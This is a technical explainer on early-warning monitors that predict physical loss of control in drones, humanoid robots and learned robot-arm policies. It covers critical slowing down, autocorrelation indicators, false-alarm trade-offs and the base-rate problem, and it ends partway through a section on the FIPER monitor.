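# Early-warning systems for loss of control in autonomous robots: interventions, false alarms and alarm thresholds

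## What is loss of control in a robot, and what does an early-warning system do?

An early-warning system takes measurements from a robot while it works and raises an alarm when the robot is about to lose control, early enough for the robot or a person to respond. Engineers have tested such systems on small drones, two-legged robots and robots whose movements come from machine learning. In the control-engineering sense used here, loss of control means that the robot and its controller can no longer keep, or return to, the intended behaviour. It does not mean an AI system escaping human authority, which is often also called loss of control.

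### The feedback loop and how it fails

Almost every robot depends on a feedback loop. Sensors measure what the robot is doing, a controller (usually a program on the robot's computer) compares that with what the robot should be doing, and the motors correct the difference. The cycle then repeats. If a draught tips a hovering quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) to the left, its gyroscope detects the rotation, the controller speeds up the left-hand propellers, and the drone levels out. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), a test drone flown with damaged propellers repeated this loop 1,000 times a second.

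A loop is stable when small disturbances die out and unstable when they grow. Delay alone can make a stable loop unstable. With a slow shower tap, for example, the bather turns up the heat, feels no change, turns it up further, gets scalded and then overcorrects. The preprint of *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) contains an example small enough to check by hand. The controlled system is 1/(s² + s + 1), where s is the variable engineers use to turn differential equations into algebra. The controller, 4.5 + 0.5/s, reacts to the present error and the sum of past errors. Together they follow a target closely. If a sluggish motor, 1/(2s + 1), is added and the controller stays the same, the stability of the whole loop depends on the roots of 2s⁴ + 3s³ + 3s² + 5.5s + 0.5. The standard Routh–Hurwitz test requires, among other things, that 3 × 3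 exceed 2 × 5.5. Since 9 is less than 11, the oscillations grow. A companion example uses a faster motor and a sensor that resonates at one frequency, and the loop is stable with either one but unstable with both.

A worn propeller causes a similar problem. The damaged blade shakes the frame and produces thrust less effectively, so the healthy rotors must compensate. The accelerometer picks up the shaking along with the drone's real motion, so the controller overcorrects and shakes the drone further. Filters that remove vibration on a healthy drone work less well on a damaged one, and every filter adds some delay.

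Van Beers and colleagues damaged the blade tips of their autonomous drone in steps. At about 30% damage, the drone consistently went into "flyaways" (uncontrolled climbs with violent swings in rotor speed), and in demanding manoeuvres it sometimes did so at 15%. At 10%, it flew nearly the same path as an undamaged drone, so nobody watching would have noticed a weakness. A similar drone whose controller relies less on the accelerometer could still hover at 55% damage. Stability therefore depends on the whole control loop, and inspecting the propeller alone would not have shown whether either drone was fit to fly.

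### Falls, and learned behaviour off its course

A legged robot can lose control by falling even when its control loop is stable. If a shove is hard enough, no step the robot's legs can make will prevent the fall.

Robots that run on a learned policy can also fail in situations that their training left out. A policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into movements, and a learned one comes from training instead of an engineer's equations. For example, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, train humanoid robots to do flips by rewarding closeness to a recorded human movement. Each training attempt ends as soon as the robot strays from the recording, so the policy never learns to recover. In simulation, the front-flip policy succeeded every time under ordinary random variation in the physical conditions, 86% of the time when that variation was doubled, and 15% of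 the time when it was quadrupled.

The forms can overlap. A robot that departs from its reference during a flip usually falls within a second or two. But loss of control also includes cases where a robot arm with a learned policy stays steady while repeatedly closing its gripper on empty air.

To test a warning system, researchers have to define the moment at which control is lost. In a second drone study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the moment when the drone rolls or pitches past 90 degrees, because the drone's attitude controller assumes smaller angles. Ju and colleagues use contact between the ground and any part of the robot except its feet. They rejected a stricter definition, the tracking error at which training attempts end, because robots often survive errors of that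 size. The same alarm can be correct under a strict definition and false under a lenient one, so two published false-alarm rates may not be comparable even for the same robot.

### One alarm from measurement to intervention

The monitor is the component that computes the warning. Van Beers and colleagues tested theirs on recordings of a 265-gram quadrotor, the CineGo, that lost control during a deliberate spin of up to 2,000 degrees a second.

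The drone logs its four rotor speeds 500 times a second. The monitor combines them into three differences, for rolling, pitching and yawing, removes the slow trend from each, and computes how closely each sample resembles the one before it. That resemblance grows when a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, a symptom of approaching instability known as critical slowing down. The recent values supply a first estimate, p, of the probability of loss of control. The monitor then compares their distribution with two references, one from normal flight and one typical of loss of control, and obtains two similarities, N and L, that add up to 1. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers into a score:

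score = pL / (pL + (1 − p)N)

With made-up values of p = 0.8, L = 0.7 and N = 0.3, the score is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. With p = 0.5, L = 0.2 and N = 0.8, it is 0.20. The monitor averages the scores from the three differences and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 0.88 for the CineGo. It also runs the same calculation in parallel over stretches of 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As a loss of control develops, the shorter stretches tend to cross the threshold first, and the time between crossings gives an estimate of the time left.

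In the intervention that follows an alarm, the robot slows down, stops, hands over to another controller or calls a person. Van Beers and colleagues worked from recordings, so no drone acted on an alarm. Their monitor is an add-on that informs a controller but does not issue corrections itself.

An early-warning system also doesn't identify the broken part, as a fault-diagnosis system does. The same high score could come from a resonating frame or a slow motor. In the propeller study, van Beers and colleagues compare this kind of warning to a sore ankle, because a person can tell that something is different from normal, and take care, without knowing why it hurts. Collision avoidance is a separate job. It keeps the robot's position within safe bounds, but a drone can stay within those bounds while its rotors oscillate harder and harder, and a perfectly stable drone can fly into a wall. The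 drone forecasting study excludes collisions and sudden breakages because they are effectively instantaneous, with no gradual build-up to measure.

### Four outcomes and a compromise

Every run of a monitored robot ends in one of four ways. The counts are those van Beers and colleagues report for the CineGo recordings.

| | Loss of control would follow without intervention | The run would go well without intervention |
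|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | True alarm (34 flights) | False alarm (2 flights) |
| No alarm, or one that comes too late | Miss (0 flights) | Correct silence (9 flights) |

The "would" in the column headings is hard to check in practice, because once an alarm has made a robot land, nobody can see how the flight would have gone otherwise. Recordings avoid this problem because nothing intervened during them. Ju and colleagues avoid it in simulation by reloading the same state and running each possible behaviour from it.

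Lead time is the time between the alarm and the loss of control. If it is shorter than the intervention needs, the alarm amounts to a miss. On a second drone, which weighed 56 grams, the monitor gave an average warning of about 0.44 seconds, which may be plenty for a control loop that runs thousands of times a second but is too short for a person to act on.

False-alarm rates need a unit. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of protective falling in humanoid robots, defines the rate as the share of stable states that the predictor mistakes for a fall, and reports rates as low as 0.06%. At that rate, a monitor that checked a stable robot 50 times a second would make 108 errors in 180,000 checks each hour. Errors tend to cluster, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but we can't calculate how many from the percentage alone.

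A threshold low enough to catch every failure would also cause false alarms, because healthy and failing robots produce overlapping scores. Suppose a monitor used only the CineGo drone's tilt angle as its score. The drone routinely tilted past 70 degrees in normal aggressive flying, and loss of control began at 90. A threshold of 40 degrees would give early warning but would also set off constant alarms in healthy flight. A threshold of 85 would reduce false alarms but leave almost no time to act, so many alarms would come too late and count as misses.

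Ju and colleagues describe the same compromise for their flips. Their score estimates the probability that the current behaviour will avoid a fall over a short horizon, so a lower score means a higher risk. The alarm is triggered when the score drops to 0.2 (a risk of 0.8 in the terms used above). Handing over earlier would give the backup behaviour more time to land the robot on its feet, but it would also interrupt more flips that were going to succeed. To set the threshold, they first capped the false-alarm rate at 1% on stable episodes held out for testing.

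A better score can reduce false alarms and give earlier warning at the same time, which moving the threshold cannot do. In *SafeFall*, one version of the predictor learned to treat only the last 0.2 seconds before impact as falling. It misjudged 0.35% of stable states and gave 0.18 seconds of warning. Another version, whose "falling" label began two-thirds of the way to impact, misjudged 4.1% and gave 1.22 seconds. Leaving the ambiguous stretch out of the training data worked better than dividing it at a single point. The predictor trained this way misjudged less than 0.1% of stable states and gave 0.41 seconds of warning. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran and Grizzle, 2025) reports no false positives and sufficient lead time for a two-legged robot that only had to stand. A system with no false alarms in a finite set of tests could still have a small false-alarm rate in service, and even a small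 rate matters a great deal when failures are rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

Take a fleet of robots that loses control once in every 1,000 missions. That frequency is the base rate. Its monitor detects 95% of the losses in time and raises a false alarm in 5% of the missions that would have gone well. Over 100,000 missions there are 100 losses of control, of which the monitor catches 95. There are also 99,900 good missions, and 5% of those is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

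95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%,

or roughly one in 54. A monitor that sounds excellent on paper is wrong 53 times out of 54 when it speaks up, and raising its detection rate to 100% would barely help (the share becomes 2.0%). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% of good missions would raise it to 8.7%.

Test results can hide how many alarms would be false in ordinary use. In the CineGo recordings, 34 of the 45 flights ended in loss of control, and 34 of the 36 alarms (94%) were real. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a fleet with one loss per 1,000 flights would have about one real alarm in 183. I would not rely on that exact figure, because the false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in eleven flights, and those flights included deliberately aggressive manoeuvres that most drones seldom perform. Still, the share of alarms that are real would certainly fall as losses became rarer.

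The alarm in the fleet example can still be useful, because loss of control is nearly nineteen times as likely after an alarm (1.9%) as before it (0.1%). That may well be reason enough for a brief slowdown, but perhaps not for an emergency landing or a call to someone who has already answered fifty false alarms. People who receive many false or unimportant alarms may respond more slowly, less often or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. The monitor can then still detect 95% of failures while people prevent a smaller share of them.

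## Which measurements show that a robot is drifting towards instability?

A better warning score can reduce both false alarms and misses, so the choice of what to measure comes before the choice of threshold. When a robot's control loop is slowly losing stability, the most general measurement to consider is how long the robot takes to recover from small disturbances. A monitor can estimate this recovery time without a model of the robot, and the recovery time can change while the robot still appears to work normally.

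### Why recovery slows

Near a steady state such as level hover, engineers can break any small deviation into patterns of motion that each grow or shrink exponentially at their own rate. These rates are the real parts of the system's eigenvalues. If all of them are negative, every pattern dies away and the robot returns to its steady state. The dominant eigenvalue is the one whose real part is closest to zero. Its pattern dies away last, so it determines how long recovery takes. Extra delay, wear or an overly aggressive controller can push that real part up towards zero. Recovery then takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. Once the real part passes zero, deviations grow. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, by Dakos, describes critical slowing down as the general mechanism behind early warnings of abrupt shifts.

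Take a robot with a single recovery rate, λ, in units of "per second". At λ = −20, half of any deviation is gone after 0.035 seconds. At λ = −2, that takes 0.35 seconds. Nobody can wait for a clean recovery in flight, because gusts and sensor noise disturb the robot continuously. But slow recovery leaves a statistical trace. More of the last deviation is still there at the next measurement, which explains the growing resemblance between samples that the CineGo monitor measures. The name of that measure is lag-1 autocorrelation, or AC1, the correlation of a signal with itself one sample earlier. Old deviations also pile up on one another, which increases the variance (the average squared size of the fluctuations). If the disturbances are random and unrelated from one sample to the next, then

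AC1 = exp(λΔt) and variance = s² / (1 − AC1²),

where Δt is the time between samples and s² is the variance of the fresh disturbance in each sample.

At 50 samples per second, a drift from λ = −20 to λ = −2 raises AC1 from 0.67 to 0.96 and the variance from 1.8s² to 13s². At 500 samples per second, the same drift raises AC1 only from 0.961 to 0.996, because the robot has less time to recover between samples. An AC1 of 0.96 means slow recovery at the lower sampling rate but fast recovery at the higher one, so an AC1 alarm threshold can't be reused on a robot with a different sampling rate.

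The formula for AC1 covers only deviations that die away without oscillating. Control loops often become unstable by oscillating, as the drones in the flight tests did. When the damping of an oscillation disappears, AC1 approaches cos(ωΔt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. Van Beers and colleagues give the limit as 1, which is close enough for slow oscillations. At 500 samples a second, the limit is 0.99 for a 10 Hz oscillation, 0.81 at 50 Hz and 0.31 at 100 Hz. If a healthy robot has an AC1 of about 0.5, a sufficiently fast oscillation would lower AC1 as it grew, and a monitor set to detect a rise would miss it.

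### Damaged propellers in 247 flights

The propeller study provides the most flights for testing whether AC1 rises as a real robot loses stability. In its preprint, van Beers and colleagues report 50 flights of an autonomous quadrotor, the DragonFly, with healthy propellers, 105 with 10% damage to one propeller's blade tips and 92 with 15% damage. Each flight lasted about a minute. The drone hovered, circled at 1.5 or 3 metres per second or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The researchers subtracted a three-sample moving average from each rotor's speed, calculated AC1 over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds and took the median for each flight, which gave one reading per rotor, or four per flight.

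AC1 rises with damage well before the level of about 30% at which this drone consistently lost control. A randomly chosen reading from the flights with 10% damage had a 0.59 probability of being higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.63), where 0.5 would mean no difference. At 15% damage the probability was 0.76 (0.72 to 0.80). The typical reading rose by 0.006 at 10% damage and by 0.027 at 15%, while the middle half of the healthy readings spanned about 0.024.

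These effects are weak, though, for an alarm on a single flight. If healthy and damaged readings followed bell curves of equal width, probabilities of 0.59 and 0.76 would correspond to gaps of about 0.3 and 1.0 standard deviations between their means. A threshold that only 5% of healthy readings exceed would then catch about 9% of the readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15% damage. Catching 80% of the readings at 15% damage would mean false alarms on about 44% of the healthy ones. These figures are rough because the real distributions have unequal widths, but no threshold would make one such reading a dependable alarm.

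Averaging ten independent readings reduces the random scatter by a factor of about three. The same 5% threshold would then catch more than 90% of drones with 15% damage, though still only about a quarter of those with 10%. That calculation is optimistic, because readings from one drone are seldom independent. The study itself treats the four rotors in a flight as independent, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the calculation suggests that slow wear is better tracked from flight to flight, to prompt inspections, than with an alarm in mid-air. Van Beers and colleagues also propose using the indicator for maintenance and for quality control in manufacturing. A monitor that compared each rotor with its own past readings could do better than the pooled figures suggest, since most of the rise came from the damaged rotor and pooling it with the three healthy ones diluted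 the signal.

The location of the damage also mattered. With 15% damage, the probability rose to 0.83 for a rear propeller and 0.70 for a front one. With 10% damage to a front propeller, it was only 0.54, with a confidence interval that includes chance. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the battery, which sits towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. They also found that the rear left motor ran 5 °C hotter than the others, which they take as a sign of a fault or damage. If that fault was already there during the healthy flights, the healthy reference also included a defect. This is a general weakness of the method, because AC1 only shows a change from a reference. A robot that is already close to instability when someone records the reference could lose control before AC1 changes noticeably.

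All 247 flights ended without a crash. Some combinations of damage and manoeuvre caused so many flyaways that the researchers could not complete the planned number of flights. They calculated AC1 only after the flights, so the experiment shows that AC1 shifts as damage increases, but not whether it could have predicted which flights would end in a flyaway.

### What else can raise the indicators

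Blade damage weakens the control loop, but it also changes how the drone shakes, which could affect the indicators even if the drone recovered as fast as before. In the formula, doubling s² doubles the variance even when stability is unchanged.

AC1 doesn't depend on the strength of the disturbances, but it does depend on whether they are related to each other. Let a stand for exp(λΔt), and suppose that successive disturbances have a correlation of b. Then

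AC1 = (a + b) / (1 + ab).

Suppose half of any deviation remains after one sample (a = 0.5). If successive disturbances are unrelated (b = 0), the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) of the robot's state is 0.5. If the correlation between successive disturbances is 0.5 (b = 0.5), AC1 rises to 0.8, although the robot recovers just as fast. A gust that lasts for many samples could have this effect on a healthy drone and trigger a false alarm in a monitor with a threshold of 0.75.

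The same ambiguity affects ecology and climate research, where scientists used these indicators long before anyone applied them to drones. They cannot hold the weather constant while a lake or an ocean current loses stability. They widely use rising variance as a warning, but it has limited ability to show that a shift is imminent, and especially to predict when it will come. With robots, engineers can run simulations that keep the disturbances the same and change only the stability.

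### Design rules and a simulated pendulum

Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, ran such simulations with an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced upright on a moving cart) and a quadrotor. They also give rules of thumb for building the indicator, which earlier work had left largely to trial and error.

The signal should come from the controller's output or the motors' response to it, because an instability in the control loop is likely to appear there. On a quadrotor, this signal can be the rotor speeds. Another variable, such as the pendulum's angle, can also work if it is known to reflect the approaching failure.

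The next step is detrending, which removes the robot's deliberate, slower movements by subtracting a moving average. The length of that average in samples, D, should satisfy

D ≤ Fs / (4Fm),

where Fs is the sampling rate and Fm is the frequency below which motion counts as ordinary control. A longer average would let ordinary manoeuvres through into the indicator. If there is no obvious Fm, the researchers recommend choosing D so that what remains behaves like the simple process described above, in which each sample is a fraction of the last one plus fresh noise.

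The window for AC1 should then cover at least 8D samples, which is two full cycles at frequency Fm when D is at its maximum. Long windows reveal lasting changes but can miss brief excursions that short windows catch.

Detrending also helps with the sampling-rate problem. Without it, AC1 would be close to 1 at 500 samples per second and could hardly rise. In the two earlier studies, the researchers recommend or choose settings that put the healthy value near 0.5. But an instability that develops slowly, at frequencies below Fm, may be harder to see after detrending, because part of it is subtracted along with the manoeuvres.

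The pendulum was sampled 100 times per second with Fm = 6.25 Hz, so the rules gave a moving average over 4 samples and an AC1 window of 32 samples, or about a third of a second. The controller planned 0.8 seconds ahead with a model that was exact for the cart and pole but left out the lag of the motor driving the cart. The researchers then multiplied the gravitational torque on the pole by different factors and ran 100 noisy simulations at each setting.

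| Gravity torque (1 = normal) | Runs in which the pole fell | Mean angle error (radians) | Median AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0029 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.0028 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.0103 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.544 | not reported |

At twice the normal torque, the pole was still about as steady as at half the normal torque, so monitoring the angle error would not have revealed a problem, although AC1 had already risen. In a second experiment, a lighter cart forced the controller to react faster and made it more sensitive to noise. The median AC1 rose from 0.71 with a 2-kilogram cart to 0.75 with 1 kilogram and 0.79 with 0.2 kilograms. One run in 100 failed at 0.2 kilograms, and every run failed at 0.1 kilograms, after an average of 0.59 seconds. In simulations without noise, the 0.1-kilogram cart kept the pole upright.

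The measurement noise was constant, so the rise in AC1 must have come from the loop itself. This answers the objection about shaking for these simulated systems, but it cannot show how much of the rise in the damaged drones' AC1 also came from the loop.

The table also shows why AC1 does not measure the distance to instability. AC1 was 0.79 both at twice the normal torque and with the 0.2-kilogram cart. Raising that torque by a further quarter still caused no falls, but halving that cart's mass made every run fail. Even for the normal pendulum, the median AC1 differed between experiments, from 0.74 in the first to 0.71 in the second. The only stated difference between them is that the cart started 10 centimetres off its target in the first. That gap of 0.03 is more than half the rise from normal to double torque, so a reference value is valid only under very similar operating conditions.

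In the quadrotor simulations, one rotor lost up to 90% of its thrust. The drone could hover at every level of thrust loss, but at 80% it lost control in every attempt at a fast figure-of-eight. AC1 rose with the loss of thrust even in hover, which suggests that an easy test could reveal a weakness that becomes dangerous only in demanding flight.

Real flights supported this only in part. Van Beers and colleagues cut the blades of one rotor to produce thrust losses of about 14.5% and 21.5%, and flew five hovers and five figures-of-eight in each condition. At 21.5%, AC1 was clearly higher in hover. Three of the five figure-of-eight flights at that loss crashed, and the other two had flyaways throughout. At 14.5%, AC1 in hover was not noticeably different from a healthy drone's. It rose only in the figure-of-eight, which the drone still completed. A hover test before the mission would therefore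 have caught the 21.5% loss but missed the 14.5% loss. The researchers explain that critical slowing down describes stability only in the robot's current operating condition, so a monitor would have to keep running through the harder parts of a mission.

### Forecasting the last second with C-BeFore

Once a loss of control is developing, AC1 climbs much further than it does with slow wear, and a monitor can work with data from a single flight. The CineGo monitor described earlier, the Cascaded Bayesian Forecaster (C-BeFore), works this way. In preliminary tests, van Beers and colleagues found that AC1 alone caused too many false alarms, so the monitor also uses the two references, one for normal flight and one for loss of control.

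The word "cascaded" refers to how the monitor estimates the time left. For example, it might use windows of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, with an alarm from the longest one treated as the moment of loss of control. If the trend is steady, the 1.0-second window crosses the threshold 0.4 seconds after the 0.6-second window does, and the 1.5-second window crosses 0.9 seconds after it. If the 1.0-second window instead crosses after only 0.1 seconds, the trend is running at four times the expected pace. The first forecast of 0.9 seconds then has 0.8 seconds left, which the monitor divides by four to get 0.2 seconds. The 1.0-second window produces its own forecast of 0.5 seconds, which counts double, so the combined estimate is (0.2 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0.4 seconds.

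The researchers tested C-BeFore on recordings of 91 losses of control by four quadrotors. On two of the drones, the losses of control were induced deliberately with a violent spin. The other two had flyaways during ordinary test flights.

| Drone and type of failure | Losses of control detected | False alarms in flights without one |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75, 56 grams, forced spin | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
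| CineGo, 265 grams, forced spin | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5, 480 grams, outdoor flyaways | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly, 510 grams, indoor flyaways | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

In the one remaining DataCan75 flight, the alarm came before the dangerous spin began, so the researchers count it as an early false positive. The average warning of 0.44 seconds mentioned earlier also comes from this drone.

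They also compared C-BeFore with four recurrent neural networks (networks that process measurements in sequence), which an earlier study by some of the same researchers had trained on DataCan75 data. The networks raised an alarm before the spin in between 6 and 32 of the 49 flights, even though the comparison used the best training run of each. C-BeFore did so in only one, a large improvement that came with shorter forecasts. The evidence from the six ordinary flights is much weaker, because the two best networks raised false alarms in two of them, just one more than C-BeFore.

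Training a network to recognize failures also requires recordings of failures, which are dangerous and expensive to collect. The researchers therefore tried a version of C-BeFore without such recordings. They replaced the measured reference for loss of control with the assumption that AC1 would be spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.0. On the CineGo, this version detected the same 34 losses of control slightly later, with the same two false alarms.

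They then applied it to the SuperKnight5 and the DamselFly, where it detected all eight flyaways. Each drone needed a new healthy reference from its own flights, and the DamselFly also needed different windows for detrending and AC1, so it is a little generous to describe this as a transfer without re-parameterization, as they do. Designers must also know roughly how long a loss of control takes to develop, because the researchers recommend a detection window of about half that time.

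The eight flyaways are probably the fairest test of C-BeFore. The researchers chose its settings for the two spinning drones with a parameter sweep. If the sweep used the same recordings as the results, those results will look better than results from new flights would. The later design rules call for an AC1 window at least eight times as long as the moving average, but the monitor still worked on the CineGo with a window only twice as long.

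Across all four drones, C-BeFore raised false alarms in 5 of 31 flights, or about 16%, though so few flights leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Some of these alarms may have been justified. The SuperKnight5's false alarm came during oscillations in rotor speed of a kind that often led to flyaways on that drone, and the monitor raised no alarm during climbs at 11 times the acceleration of gravity. A pilot might well want to know about such oscillations, but if the drone lands at every alarm, the warning would still cut the flight short.

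All three studies come from the same group at Delft University of Technology and cover only quadrotors and a simulated pendulum. Van Beers and colleagues cite work by others that used the same indicators on haptic devices, machines that let a user feel simulated or remote forces. In the propeller study, however, they point out that such earlier engineering work did not consider a controller that actively drives the system. An independent test on a walking robot or a robot arm would therefore add more confidence than another quadrotor test at Delft.

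### What monitors with a model can add

A monitor with a model of the robot can estimate how far the robot is from losing control, which AC1 cannot do. One approach uses the safe flight envelope, the set of speeds, angles and rotation rates within which an aircraft can keep control. Engineers find this envelope through reachability analysis, for example by calculating the backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the robot can return to its steady state within a given time. An alarm can then sound as the robot nears the edge of the envelope. Civil aircraft already have envelope protection systems.

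The calculation becomes very large for a quadrotor. A grid with 20 values for each of 6 variables has 64 million points, and with the 12 variables engineers normally use for a quadrotor's position, attitude and motion, it has about 4 × 10¹⁵. Van Beers and colleagues describe one workaround, which reduces the problem to six variables and samples it with random simulations. The resulting envelope applies only to the model and controller used in the calculation. If a propeller breaks, the real envelope shrinks while the stored one stays the same, so the monitor may give no warning as the drone leaves the region from which it could recover.

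The two approaches agree when the model is right. In a supplement to the propeller study, van Beers and colleagues simulated a mass on a spring that becomes unstable when its controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to errors) exceeds 4.59. As they raised the gain in steps towards that value, AC1 increased, while the backward reachable set and the disk margin shrank. The disk margin measures how much the control loop's strength and delay can change together before the loop becomes unstable.

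Another approach compares the robot's measured response with the response a model predicts. The difference is called a residual, and a residual that keeps growing suggests that something has changed. A damaged drone's flight path may look normal while its motors work harder, so the choice of measurement matters here too.

In the Delft hover flights, for example, the researchers estimated the loss of thrust from the extra speed that the damaged rotor needed to keep the drone in the air. If thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, as in their simulator, a rotor that has lost 14.5% of its thrust must turn about 8% faster. The extra speed revealed damage that AC1 in hover did not, and it also showed which rotor was damaged. But a heavier load, a change in the wind or an inaccurate model could also produce a residual and cause a false alarm. The model must be accurate enough in every normal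 manoeuvre for a real fault to stand out.

Neither AC1 nor a residual would predict a sudden fault, such as a propeller snapping off. But a residual could reveal the break within a few samples, perhaps soon enough for another controller to take over. For gradual changes, van Beers and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. When AC1 rose, engineers would measure the robot's behaviour again, update the model and recalculate the remaining margin.

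## How are falls and failures of learned robot behaviour predicted?

When a walking robot trips on a cable, its control loop may work normally until its foot catches, so there is no slowing recovery for AC1 to detect. Researchers usually predict such falls, and the failures of robot arms that run on learned policies, by computing a warning score with a neural network or a statistical comparison built from earlier runs. If those runs include failures, researchers have to decide which moments count as failing, and that decision affects both lead time and false alarms.

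### Training a fall predictor

*SafeFall* studied falls of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Experiments on the real robot revealed six causes of falls: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays, and joints that behave differently from the model. *SafeFall* reproduced these in simulation, one to three at a time, and collected 81,920 runs, each ending in a fall after attempts to recover.

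The predictor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. At each step, it receives the pelvis's tilt and rate of rotation and the angle and speed of each joint, and it classifies the robot's state as safe or falling.

Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, so the researchers label the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last fraction of a second before impact as falling. They exclude the ambiguous gap in between from training. They also tried versions trained without this gap, and a simpler network that takes only the last five time steps as input.

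| Network | "Falling" label starts | Ambiguous stretch | Stable states misjudged | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.1 s before impact | left out | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| GRU | 0.2 s before impact | left out | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| GRU | 0.4 s before impact | left out | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| GRU | 0.2 s before impact | labelled safe | 0.35% | 0.18 s |
| Five-step network | 0.2 s before impact | left out | 0.09% | 0.44 s |
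| Five-step network | 0.2 s before impact | labelled safe | 0.71% | 0.24 s |

Starting the label at 0.4 instead of 0.1 seconds before impact adds 0.41 seconds of warning and quadruples the errors. The choice of network matters far less than leaving out the ambiguous stretch. With the stretch left out, every version gives more warning than the length of its "falling" label, probably because the training never penalizes an alarm in the unlabelled part. (The paper's text attributes the 0.41 seconds to the 0.1-second label, but its table lists it under 0.2 seconds.)

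These error rates probably come from runs like those in the training data, which all end in a fall. If so, a "stable state" is an early moment in a run that later ends in a fall, and the rates may not hold for a day of uneventful walking. The predictor also depends on the gait, and the researchers had to retrain it when they switched to a walking controller with a different style.

An alarm switches control to a protective policy that makes the robot fall with less damage. The researchers trained this policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) and penalised impacts to the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as impacts to the shins and shoulders. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force was 68% lower than when the walking controller stayed in control. It was 59% lower than in damping mode, a more demanding comparison in which the joints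 only resist fast movement. On the real robot, the peak impulse was 22% lower than in damping mode.

The real-robot tests included pushes, a trip while running at 3 metres per second and a misstep off a 30-centimetre platform. The paper reports zero false positives in the push tests but not the number of pushes, so the false-positive rate can't be estimated.

### Zero false alarms, for one kind of push

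Prabhakaran and Grizzle base their claim of zero false positives on 200 simulated pushes to the centre of the back of Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, while it stood still. Some pushes were sudden and others built up gradually. The standing controller can withstand sudden pushes of up to 207 newtons, but gradual ones of only up to 29 newtons. The average lead time was 1.17 seconds, and switching to the manufacturer's controller at the alarm prevented 97% of the falls.

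Only pushes that Digit would have withstood could produce a false alarm as defined here, and the paper does not state how many of the 200 were of this kind. Even if Digit would have withstood all 200, a monitor with a 1.5% chance of a false alarm on each push would have about a 1 in 20 chance of raising none.

The training data contained only pushes from behind. When the researchers pushed the simulated robot at 16 points on its front, back and sides, the false-positive rate rose to 0.08 on average and to 0.13 for side pushes. Further training with side pushes lowered the rate to between 0 and 0.003, but the average lead time for pushes at an angle fell from 1.43 to 1.26 seconds.

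The researchers pushed the real Digit with a pole. They report 13 runs but list 14 pushes. The predictor classified seven of these pushes as leading to a fall. The recovery controller took over each time, so nobody knows whether Digit would have fallen without it, and the paper gives the false-positive rate on hardware as unknown.

### Signs that a robot arm is about to fail

A robot arm that misses a cup may carry on for another half-minute, moving an empty gripper to where the cup should go. Unlike a fall, this failure has no moment of impact from which to measure how early a warning came. The control policies discussed here learn from human demonstrations, and many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs, gives their success rates as 80–90% on tasks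 they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones.

Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the scene is. The policy converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor measures how far it is from the embeddings recorded in successful runs. Successful runs are safe and easy to collect. But a capable policy often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes, so unfamiliarity alone can cause many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

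Other monitors look for disagreement among the policy's outputs. Most of these policies plan in action chunks, which are short sequences of movements. The robot carries out the first part of a chunk, then the policy plans again. Planning is partly random, so a monitor can request several chunks for the same image and compare them. It can also compare each chunk with the overlapping part of the previous one, which takes less computing time. In *SAFE*, generating ten chunks instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

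A trained classifier can instead predict failure from the policy's internal features, the numbers inside its network just before it produces a movement. This takes less than a millisecond, but training the classifier requires failed runs. On new tasks, the probability that a VLA assigns to its own output separated failures from successes barely better than chance.

The remaining approach is to judge progress on the task, usually by showing the camera images to a general vision-language model and asking whether the robot is succeeding. This can reveal an arm that moves smoothly without making progress, but it is slow. One such monitor took 2.3 seconds per check in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026). Römer and colleagues also object that these monitors respond only once the error is visible.

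### FIPER: an unfamiliar scene and an uncertain policy

Römer and colleagues built a monitor, FIPER, that combines measures of unfamiliarity and disagreement. It needs only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER passes the embedding of the current observation, O, through two small networks. One of them, g, keeps its random initial weights. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's output on successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs,

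‖f(O) − g(O)‖,

which is small for familiar observations and tends to grow for others, because f has never learned to copy g there.

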